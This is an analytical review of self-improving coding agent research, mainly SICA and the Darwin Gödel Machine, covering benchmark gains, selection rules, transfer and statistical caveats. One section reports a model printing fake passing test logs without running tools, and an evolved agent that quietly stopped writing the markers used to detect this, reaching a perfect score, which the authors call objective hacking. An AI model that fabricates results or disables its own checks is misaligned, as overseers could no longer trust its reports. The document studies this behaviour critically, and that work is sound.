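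In one round of editing, recorded in a published log, a sub-agent compared earlier versions in the archive, looked at the problems they had done best and worst on, and recommended a tool for summarizing file changes. The coding sub-agent wrote the tool, tested it and fixed the errors. Another coding sub-agent then tried to run the complete new agent, but the command failed after two minutes, so it tested only the new tool. The round took about ten minutes, though some take closer to an hour.

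The agent in this log edited its code with a tool that changes part of a file. The starting agent could only overwrite whole files, so an earlier round had presumably added the tool. Self-reference therefore had some effect, since the agent was using an old improvement to make new ones.

### From 17% to 53%

The main run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. The test problems included a fixed random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive programming. Two more benchmarks tested file editing and symbol location, which means finding where code defines a name.

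| | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 13 | Round 14 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 17% | 38% | 27% | 47% | 27% | 53% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65% | 54% | 64% | 61% | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| File editing | 82% | 88% | 93% | 88% | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Symbol location | 35% | 31% | 33% | 40% | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Average cost per problem | $1.91 | $2.70 | $2.03 | $2.03 | $1.66 | $2.20 | $1.70 |
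| Average time per problem | 130 s | 148 s | 129 s | 126 s | 113 s | 117 s | 115 s |

The SWE-bench score rose in jumps. It barely changed for three rounds, jumped to 38%, then varied between 27% and 37% until it reached 47% in round 9. It stayed at around 45% for three more rounds, fell to 27% in round 13 and finished just above 50%. The weaker agent from round 13 did not need repairing, because the next edit could start from a better agent in the archive.

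With one attempt at each of 50 tasks, the standard error could be up to about seven points. A rise of 36 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but many of the smaller changes could be noise. One attempt at 50 tasks can give only even percentages, so scores such as 17% presumably average several attempts or leave out some tasks. Overall utility, the loop's own measure, improved much less than the headline score. It rose from about 0.59 to 0.68, according to a rough calculation from the published averages that weights the four benchmarks equally and ignores timeouts.

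It is also hard to match the jumps to particular edits. In round 9 the agent added a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of Python code, which could well help it fix bugs. But the edit listed for round 4, when the score rose from 22% to 38%, only simplified some tests to make the agent's code easier to maintain. That edit can hardly have enabled the agent to fix eight more bugs by itself. The jump may have been partly luck, or the edit may have allowed tools from earlier rounds to work properly.

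The 50 tasks were not held out, because their results determined which agent made the next edit, and that agent could look up the tasks it had failed before deciding what to change. The 53% is also the highest of 16 measurements. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), warns that reusing tasks in this way can make adaptation to a test look like general progress.

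SICA's main experiment also lacks a fixed-improver control, which would have been a natural comparison because it amounts to Meta Agent Search applied to a full coding agent. Without that control, SICA provides good evidence that an agent can edit its own code and end up with a much higher score, but not that the later agents were better editors.

### Faster file editing

Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to features that made editing faster and less expensive. The starting agent had to write out a whole file to change one line, and it had only five minutes for each problem. They suspect this limit pushed the first scores below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would normally achieve. An agent that needed seven minutes to fix a bug would fail until it had a quicker way to edit files. Ordinary SWE-bench results depend less on speed.

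A comparison with a hand-built agent supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had reached 53.0% on the full SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by April 2025. The tasks and time limits differ, so the match with SICA's 53% is partly a coincidence. Still, the comparison suggests that SICA spent much of its run catching up with what human programmers had already achieved with the same model.

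### When the model is already strong

SICA gained little when Robeyns and colleagues ran it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The o3-mini model alone scores 87% and 79% on these at its highest effort setting, an average of 83%. SICA averaged 76%. The scaffold may have lowered the score, although the two averages might come from different effort settings.

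In many of these runs, the main agent passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent and used little else in the scaffold. Some rounds added components meant to encourage careful reasoning, but Robeyns and colleagues suspect that these interrupted a model that had already learned to reason in its own way during training. They call the result saturation of the agent framework and take it as a sign that there are limits to what a system can achieve by changing only its scaffold.

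A scaffold can also fail to help because the model is too weak. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Tailin Zhou (2026) let a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult environments but did not rise on the NetHack Learning Environment, which was beyond the model's ability. Bug fixing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably suited SICA because the model could already solve many of the tasks and the starting scaffold limited it.

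### Few new ideas

Robeyns and colleagues reported that the hardest part was getting the agent to think of changes that were new, feasible and interesting. When it chose badly, it still spent a long time implementing the change, and an even more expensive benchmark run followed. Failed attempts stayed in the archive, where later agents could in principle learn from them.

Early ideas tended to shape later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, its next suggestions were often variations on it, and the quality of the whole run could suffer. Even the successful run produced a narrow range of edits. Of the 14 that Robeyns and colleagues list, about ten concern file editing or the display of changes, and the rest help the agent search or summarize code. None introduces a new way to plan a repair or choose between possible fixes.

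Because of this dependence on early ideas, a single run is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves, and repeating it is expensive at $7,000 a run. The selection rule probably makes the problem worse. SICA keeps every agent it has made but always uses the one with the highest utility to make the next edit, so a modest early lead can determine the direction of many later rounds. A greedy variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine later used a similar rule, while the main version could also select lower-scoring agents to produce successors.

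## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a wider range of agents produce new ones than SICA did. It keeps an archive of every agent that still runs and can still edit code, and almost any of them can become the parent of the next agent. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from evolution, in which a trait of little immediate value may later become part of something useful. They call agents that play this role "stepping stones".

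The archive begins with a single agent. For SWE-bench, the agent runs on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another that can only display or overwrite whole files. Its prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see.

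### Choosing a parent

Each round starts with a random draw from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to its weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

α is the agent's benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of viable children it already has. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals 0.5 when α is 0.5. The second factor halves the weight after the first viable child, cuts it to a third of its original value after the second, and so on.

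| Score | Viable children | First factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

An agent that scores 30% and has no children is slightly more likely to be the next parent than one that scores 50% and has four. If the archive held only those two, their chances would be 54% and 46%. Strong agents still have an advantage, since a childless agent at 50% is about four times as likely to be chosen as a childless agent at 30%. The system excludes only agents with a perfect score.

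Luck also affects the choice, because each score comes from a limited number of tasks. An agent that would normally solve 24 of 60 tasks (40%) may happen to solve 30 (50%), which raises its weight from 0.27 to 0.50. The second factor limits this effect by lowering the agent's weight with every viable child. Under SICA's rule, a lucky agent would keep making the edits until another agent beat its inflated score.

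### From a failed task to a new agent

The system then chooses what to change in the parent. It usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. However, Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, points out that on SWE-bench it sometimes uses one of three goals that the designers wrote in advance: "solve empty patches", for agents that finish without changing anything; "solve stochasticity", for results that vary between attempts; and "solve context length", for conversations that grow too long for the model. The system considers them in that order and adopts each applicable goal with a probability of 25%. By that rule, between 42% and 75% of SWE-bench rounds start from a failed task, depending on how many of the goals apply. On Polyglot, every round does.

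OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, then diagnoses the failure. It receives the parent's source code, the log of the parent's attempt and the patch it produced, along with the original bug report, the hidden tests and their results. o1 is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not one specific to this bug or project. It writes the proposal as a GitHub issue, the same form as a SWE-bench problem. The parent receives this issue but not the failed task that prompted it. It solves the issue like any other, except that it edits its own code, and the edited copy is the child.

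Suppose an agent has to fix one line of a long file and accidentally deletes a function while rewriting the rest. Given the log, o1 might propose a tool that changes only a chosen range of lines, and the parent agent would then write it. Something like this happened early in the SWE-bench run, when, according to He, three different failures led o1 to propose the same line-range editing tool.

The child first attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can't, the system discards it; otherwise, the child normally attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. This saves money on weak agents and gives more precise scores to strong ones. On Polyglot, a child that solves over 40% of its first 10 exercises goes on to a set of 50. Viable children join the archive with their scores,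 and the next round begins. Each run produced 80 agents, with two rounds running in parallel on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot.

### What the agents cannot edit

An agent can change its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language models' weights, the benchmark, the formula for choosing parents, or how the system scores agents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept this outer loop fixed because their computing budget was limited. Testing whether a different selection formula works better would require running a whole search with it, and they expect that evolving the formula as well could take exponentially more computation.

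The choice of what to change also lies largely outside the agent. In the experiments, o1 analysed the parents' logs from the first round to the last, although Zhang and colleagues describe each parent as analysing its own. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself. Improvements to the agent may help it carry out o1's proposals, but they do not make o1 better at choosing what to propose. SICA was more self-referential in this respect, since its agent studied the archive and picked the next improvement itself.

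On Polyglot the division goes further, because the agents run on o3-mini when they solve exercises and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they edit their own code. The scaffold is the same for both tasks.

### Gains over 80 rounds

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The tasks came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: 153 from Django (a framework for building websites), 25 from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and 22 from Astropy (an astronomy library). The tasks were not held out, because the system used the scores to help choose parents and gave the failures to o1 to read.

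The Polyglot results come closer to a held-out test. On the 50 exercises used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all 225 exercises, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. If the best agent again solved 19 of the original 50, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%, compared with about 14% for the first agent. The estimated score on those 175 exercises still doubled, though the gain was smaller than on the original 50, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents.

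Zhang and colleagues also ran the system three times on Polyglot. The final scores on the 50-exercise set averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but they make it unlikely that the first result was a fluke. The SWE-bench result, however, comes from a single run.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the archive was useful, since a rule that always builds on the highest-scoring agent would have skipped both ancestors. That is plausible, although the drops were measured on 60 tasks and may be partly noise. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version without the archive and another without self-modification, and both did worse than the full system.

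### What changed in the code

Six changes separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench. In the order in which Zhang and colleagues list them, the agent came to:

1. Check its patch before finishing, and start again if the patch was empty or changed only test files, up to three attempts in all.
2. View a chosen range of lines in a file.
3. Edit a file by replacing an exact piece of text, in place of overwriting the whole file.
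4. Summarize older messages when a conversation grew too long for the model, keeping the last two in full.
5. Produce up to three acceptable patches, run the project's existing tests on each, and choose one.
6. Show the model its earlier patches and their test results before each new attempt.

The third change, string replacement, probably mattered most. Like SICA's first agent, the starting agent had to write out a whole file to change one line. Even if Claude made a mistake in only one line in 2,000, about 39% of its rewrites of a 1,000-line file would contain an error. With string replacement, the agent supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text appears exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error. Agent 24 introduced this change and scored 40.5%, by which point its lineage had gained about two thirds of the eventual 30 points.

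Agent 6 had tried something similar and scored 23.3%. It still overwrote whole files by default and added separate modes for editing by line number and by piece of text, each with its own required fields. It also rejected edits in these modes if they changed too much of the first or last three lines of a file, which could block a good change near the top. Zhang and colleagues use the two agents to show how much an idea's implementation matters, and why it helps to have an archive that allows several attempts. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. Agent 24 had also inherited the ability to view part of a file, and the two percentages can only come from different numbers of tasks (14 of 60 and 81 of 200).

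Anthropic had already used string replacement in its own agent for the same version of Claude, after its engineers tried several ways of editing files and found this one the most reliable. Their tool has the same rule about a single match and the same names for the two pieces of text, "old_str" and "new_str". These similarities suggest that o1 and Claude were drawing on an existing design, although the names are fairly obvious choices for a programmer.

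The designers had already supplied some of the parts for the fifth change. The starting agent's code included instructions for running a project's tests and imported a function called "score_tie_breaker" for choosing between patches, but its main routine used neither. The fifth change made the agent generate several patches and use these parts. The first, fourth and fifth changes also correspond closely to the three goals the designers wrote in advance. This is a reason to credit the designers with some of the direction of the search, though it does not prove that those rounds began from the goals.

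Like the improver that the Self-Taught Optimizer produced, the later agents improved partly by making more attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did badly. But the agents do more than sample repeatedly from one prompt, because after the sixth change each new attempt can respond to the previous attempt's test results.

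The best Polyglot agent developed in a similar way. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each, and stops early if they pass. Its editing tool gained string replacement, insertion at a given line and an undo command. A later change sorted the test output by language, listed the failing tests and error messages, and added short advice for the next attempt. The two runs had different tasks and used different models to solve them, but both arrived at finer editing and repeated attempts with feedback. These may be the easiest large improvements to make to such a basic agent.

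### Comparison with agents designed by people

OpenHands was then the best open-source agent on SWE-bench whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked. It scored 51.0% on the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, one point (two tasks) more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent with the same version of Claude. The evolved agent therefore roughly matched a strong human design without any person choosing the individual changes. Zhang and colleagues add that it fell short of the best closed-source agents of the time.

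The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent looks weak next to Anthropic's agent. In outline, both consisted of a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Yet Anthropic reports a score of 49% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while the starting agent scored 20% on a different set of tasks. The comparison is rough, but a simple scaffold could evidently get far more out of this model than the starting agent did, and much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain came from closing that gap. Anthropic's engineers put a lot of work into the descriptions and error handling of their two tools, which may explain why such similar agents scored so differently.

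The comparison on Polyglot is with Aider, the coding tool whose developer created the benchmark. The starting agent scored below Aider, and the best evolved agent scored well above it. This is the better result for automatic design, although the test allowed one attempt instead of Aider's usual two.

Sakana AI's own account of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, suggests that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed agents. Scores have risen since. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites later systems of the same family that reached 56.7% and then 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, but they ran on different models, so it is unclear from these scores how much the loops themselves improved.

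### Transfer to other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent kept its advantage when they changed the model, the benchmark or the programming language. An agent that had only adapted to one model and one set of tasks would lose that advantage.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
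| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The largest gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the search. It scored no better than its predecessor with the starting scaffold, but 40 points higher with the evolved one. This suggests that the starting scaffold had been limiting the models' scores. The test used the same 200 tasks as before, so it shows transfer between models but not between tasks.

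The best evidence for transfer between tasks is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, within two points of the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weak: the Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or nine tasks out of 200, which could be chance. One explanation is that working on large existing projects is harder for an agent than writing a single file, so improvements made for the harder setting also help in the easier one.

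The evolved Polyglot agent also improved little on the original when run with other models. With either version of Claude, it gained just over one percentage point, or about three exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but gains this small are well within the noise. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0% of the exercises and o3-mini only 14.2%. The evolved scaffold raised o3-mini to 30.7%, close to Claude's starting score, so the changes may mostly have removed difficulties that o3-mini had with the original scaffold and Claude did not.

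The Darwin Gödel Machine's key assumption is that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at rewriting itself. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, and the final scaffold barely raised Claude's own score on the exercises. The doubling of o3-mini's score is therefore poor evidence that the agents had become better at editing themselves.

Transfer between programming languages worked better. Zhang and colleagues ran the system using only the Python exercises in Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other five languages. It did about as well on those as the agent evolved on all six languages, and far better than the starting agent.

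### The hidden tests in the diagnosis prompt

Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, it could in principle pass on the answers. An agent whose code contained the solutions to particular Django bugs would score well without being better at programming. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions. They add that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models.

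The reply is convincing as far as copied answers are concerned. None of the six changes in the best SWE-bench agent contains the solution to a particular bug, and an agent that had only stored Django patches would not have doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot. The loop also makes copying harder because the parent is never shown the failed task. Any answer would have to reach it through an issue that o1 is instructed to keep general.

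A milder form of adaptation is harder to rule out. The first change in the SWE-bench agent recognizes test files partly by checking whether their path begins with "tests/". That works for Django and Sphinx, which supplied all of the first 60 tasks. Astropy keeps its tests in nested folders, so the check would mistake many of them for source files and accept a patch that changed only those files. A top-level "tests" folder is a common convention, and a human programmer might have written the same rule. But a loop that revises an agent based on its failures in a small set of projects can produce code that is general in form and still suits those projects best. Testing on held-out tasks from other projects would catch this kind of adaptation, which a manual search for hard-coded answers would miss.

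### A perfect score for hiding a fault

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to tackle a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it described running six tests for a Django fix, printed a plausible log in which all six passed, and concluded that the fix worked, although no test had run. Sakana AI notes that such a log stays in the conversation, where the model later treats it as a genuine result.

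To detect invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. When Claude invented a tool call, it tended to copy the markers from earlier records, so a marker in text Claude had written indicated an invented call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool calls and, only if it achieved that, up to one more for using a tool in every call to Claude. The final score was the average across tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents because agents that could see it defeated it more often.

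The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use, and later versions removed tool results from Claude's text when no tool had run. This keeps invented results from misleading Claude later, though Claude can still invent them.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications to the starting agent. It had stopped writing the markers into the record, although it was instructed not to change them. Claude then had no markers to copy, so the check found none, whether or not Claude was inventing tool calls. The change looks like routine tidying in the code, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and compare it to reward hacking.

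The Self-Taught Optimizer's false "accuracy" of 1000% was obviously impossible, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's false score of 2.0 was the same score a real solution would have received. Hiding the checking code did not prevent the failure, because the check depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. A safer design would record tool use outside the code that the agent can edit.

Sakana AI credits the archive with making the problem easy to find, since it preserves every modification along with its parent. A person still had to read the change, because agent 114 had the highest score in the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in the main experiments in isolated environments with time limits and monitored their code changes, and they report no harmful behaviour. In the notes to their published code, they warn that programs written by the models could still act destructively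 because of limited ability or poor alignment, though openly malicious behaviour is very unlikely.

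## Did self-reference cause the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains?

Zhang and colleagues compared the full Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed-improver control, in which the starting agent made every edit. On SWE-bench, the control's best agent scored 39.0% and the full system's scored 50.0%. Both runs began at 20%, so the control gained 19 of the full system's 30 points without self-reference. On Polyglot, the control gained 14 of the full system's 24 points.

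### Four versions of the loop

Two other versions kept self-editing but changed how the system chose the next parent. A greedy version always chose the highest-scoring agent in the archive, much as SICA does. A version without an archive always chose the newest viable agent, even if it scored lower than the one before it.

| Version | Agent that makes the edit | Next parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
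|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | Weighted random draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | Highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent | Weighted random draw from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent | Newest viable agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version without an archive, agents rewrote themselves for 80 rounds, as in the full system, but gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Each viable child replaced its parent regardless of its score, so this version did not favour good edits over bad ones. Self-editing therefore achieved very little without selection, while the version with selection but no self-editing achieved more than half of the full gain.

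Choosing parents greedily hurt performance about as much as removing self-reference by keeping the improver fixed. Zhang and colleagues did not test the greedy rule with a fixed improver, so their results don't show whether the two losses add up.

The control also tests only one part of self-improvement. In both the full system and the control, o1 proposed the changes, and only the agent that carried them out differed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system whose agents can also edit the proposal step, calls that step a bottleneck on the Darwin Gödel Machine's capacity for self-improvement. An agent that chose its own improvements might gain either more or less from self-reference.

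### One run of each kind

Each version ran only once on SWE-bench, so the 11-point gap between the full system and the fixed improver could partly reflect luck. Even a finished agent gets different scores when it repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A whole search should vary more, because a lucky edit in an early round affects every agent descended from it.

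The Polyglot evidence is somewhat stronger because Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times there. Those runs averaged 40.7%, while the single run with a fixed improver reached 28.0%. If fixed-improver runs vary as much as full-system runs, a standard t-test gives a probability of about 4% for a gap this large between two equally good versions. That is reasonable evidence of a difference, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

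The best agents' scores may also come from different sets of tasks. The system tested agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks only if they did well on the first 60. The greedy version's 39.7% cannot be a score on 200 tasks, where each task is worth half a percentage point, so it probably comes from the smaller set. About 42% of the tasks in the smaller set concern the documentation tool Sphinx, compared with 12.5% in the larger one. Testing the best agent from every version on the same new tasks, several times each, would remove this problem at a small fraction of the cost of another search.

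The full system also cost more on SWE-bench, about $22,000 by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, compared with about $10,000 for the fixed-improver version. Much of the extra money probably went to testing, because the full system produced more viable agents and its better agents cost more to run. Another $12,000 would have more than doubled the fixed improver's budget, but its progress had slowed early in the run, so extra rounds might not have helped much. Zhang and colleagues argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stalls, but a single pair of runs with unequal budgets is weak evidence that self-reference caused the difference.

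### The best of many agents

Every score in the table belongs to the best agent of its run, so luck biases it upward. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, show how large this bias can be. They compared three methods of searching for scaffolds to answer questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Two were evolutionary or agent-based searches. The third asked a model for scaffolds independently until it had 50 that ran, and kept the best. The scaffold chosen by each method scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions used to choose it. A hand-written majority-vote scaffold lost only about five points, so harder questions probably explain only part of the fall. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues tested them again on the 2024 questions.

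After repeated testing, independent sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve, a much more complicated evolutionary system. Gideoni and colleagues recommend giving promising scaffolds a longer second test. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly progresses from 10 to 60 to 200 tasks, so it should be less biased than those searches.

The bias also matters less for the gap between versions than for the total gain. Rong He estimates from the public logs that an agent's score would vary across repeated tests with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If all agents were equally good, the top score among the full system's 41 viable agents would be about 5.0 points too high, and the top score among the fixed improver's 26 would be about 4.6 points too high. Luck could therefore inflate both versions' gains, but it would add only about half a point to the difference between them.

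### Did the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

The final scores cannot show how the improvement came about. Since rounds usually start from a failed task, the system may appear to learn from its mistakes. This was tested using logs from the full, fixed-improver and no-archive versions on both benchmarks.

If the diagnosis guided the edit, the new agent should be more likely to solve the task that prompted the edit than the other tasks its parent failed. For one edit, the difference is

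d = Y(e) − average Y over the parent's other failures

where e is the failed task that o1 read about, and Y is 1 if the new agent solves a task and 0 if it does not. Directedness is the average of d across edits. A positive value means that edits tend to repair the failures that prompted them.

The system picks the failed task at random, so we can calculate how often an edit would repair that task by chance. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If the choice of task had no influence on the edit, the chosen task has a 10% chance of being among the four. Across the 145 edits with suitable records, these chances add up to 16.4 expected repairs, but only 12 edits repaired their chosen task.

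The new agents solved 8.3% of the tasks that prompted their edits and 11.6% of the other tasks their parents had failed. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0 points). In the full system's SWE-bench run, the new agents solved none of the 23 targeted tasks, although about three would be expected by chance. Edits also did not tend to help with other tasks in the same programming language or software project.

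By He's calculation, the test had a 96% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for the target and a 72% chance of detecting a six-point one. It could easily have missed smaller advantages.

An edit can be useful even if its directedness is low. An agent that gains a reliable way to replace text in a file may do better on hundreds of tasks, and the task that prompted the change need not benefit more than the rest. The instructions to o1 also favoured such general edits. But the low directedness is evidence against the idea that the agents improved by working through their failures one at a time.

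Edits with a goal that the designers wrote in advance raised scores about as much as edits based on a failed task. Across the three SWE-bench runs, the average change was 0.34 points for the first kind and 0.33 for the second. The designers may have influenced which features the agents acquired, since every well-tested agent that came from the goal of avoiding empty patches had a lower rate of empty patches than its parent. But the prewritten goals do not explain why the scores rose so much.

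### Small models revising their own instructions

Under other conditions, a model can direct its edits at a specific failure. In a controlled experiment by He, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revised the instructions it followed when answering 180 reasoning questions. For each revision, it saw one question it had answered incorrectly, its own response and the correct answer. Of 27 revised sets of instructions, 14 led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

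Most of these revisions still made the model worse overall. Its score fell by 19 points on average, partly because many revisions rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of answers. But when the original instructions contained planted mistakes, such as a rule to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average, because correcting one bad rule could repair many failures.

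A second study kept the answer format outside the editable text and measured the results on held-out questions. Showing Qwen3-4B its own failure on a question made a repair 20 points more likely than showing it a different failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the advantage was about seven points and could have been chance. Over eight rounds of revision, Qwen3-4B gained 13 to 15 points if it started with a bad rounding rule and less than one point if it started with sound instructions. Two forms of the loop and GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts, all ended at similar scores.

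These results suggest one reason scaffolds like the Darwin Gödel Machine's first one improve so much. A file editor that can only overwrite whole files resembles a planted mistake, since repairing it helps with many tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the small models were shown the failures directly and revised instructions instead of a full coding agent.

### How good was the average edit?

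He also measured how much each viable edit changed the score, using only tasks that both parent and child had attempted.

| SWE-bench run | Viable edits measured | Mean change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39 | +1.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Fixed improver | 24 | −0.7 points | 6.9 points |
| No archive | 25 | +0.1 points | 3.3 points |

A typical edit in the full system repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six that the parent had solved. The averages slightly favour self-editing, but the 1.8-point difference between the first two rows has a standard error of about the same size. Even if the average gain of 1.1 points per edit is accurate, six average edits would add only about seven points. The six edits between the starting agent and the best one came with a gain of 30 points, so they must have been much better than average.

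If self-improvement compounded, better agents should also have made better edits. When one agent scored ten points higher than another, its edits changed the score by about 1.5 points less, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points less to 0.2 points more. The parent's quality and the size of the change were measured on separate halves of the tasks, because otherwise a lucky score would make a parent look better and its edits look worse.

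The mean change also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. The easiest improvements may have run out, so this does not prove that later agents were worse editors.

### How selection can raise scores without better edits

A search can make steady progress even if its edits have no effect on average. Suppose the true effects of 40 edits to one agent follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. About half the edits make the agent worse, but the best one will typically be 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping it gains about 14 points.

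Selecting in stages gains more than selecting once from the same number of edits. If the search makes 20 edits, keeps the best agent and then makes 20 edits to that one, each stage gains about 12 points. The total is about 24 points, even though the improver has not improved. These gains are real, unlike the bias from lucky test scores, because the selected agents have better code and their descendants inherit it.

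The spread of 6.4 points is He's estimate for the full system after removing testing noise. He assumed that edits in the no-archive run had no real effect, so their spread of 3.3 points was all noise. The squares of independent spreads add, so removing that noise from the full system's measured spread of 7.2 points leaves √(7.2² − 3.3²), or 6.4.

He then simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times. The effects of simulated edits averaged zero and varied by the amount estimated for that run, with smaller effects for agents that had less room to improve. The simulation also used each run's observed share of viable agents and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents.

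| SWE-bench run | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations | Observed best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Fixed improver | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

Selection among edits whose average effect is zero could therefore have produced all three results. The ranges are also so wide that one run of each version can establish little. If the first two sets of results are roughly normally distributed, a run with a fixed improver would beat a run of the full system about a quarter of the time.

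Even with an average effect of zero, the edits drew on o1 and Claude's programming knowledge. The models proposed and wrote sensible features, some of which helped a great deal while others made the agent worse. Random typing would have broken almost any program, so it would not have given selection such useful variation. The simulation takes the size of that variation from the logs and does not model where it came from.

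The simulation's settings come from the runs it reproduces, so the close match between simulated and observed scores is less impressive than it looks. He therefore describes the simulation as a check of whether selection is sufficient. The match for the no-archive run is almost automatic, since scores can rise only through noise in a simulation where edits do nothing. It is also unclear why edits should have had no real effect in that run and large effects in the full system, when both began with the same agent and the same method of proposing changes.

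The estimate of testing noise may be too low. The variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly two to five points on 58 tasks. If the noise were four points instead of 2.3, the real spread of the full system's edits would be about 4.5 points, and the best of 40 would gain about ten points instead of 14. Selection would still raise scores, but the simulated runs would probably end lower, so other causes would have to explain more of the gain.

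The data are also compatible with a small positive average effect. In the no-archive run, He could rule out only mean gains of more than about half a point per viable edit, under the assumed amounts of noise and variation. The logs are also consistent with a few edits being well directed and many not.

### More edits that worked

During the SWE-bench run, the share of edits that produced a viable agent rose when agents edited themselves and fell when the fixed improver made the edits. This is the clearest evidence that self-reference contributed to the gains.

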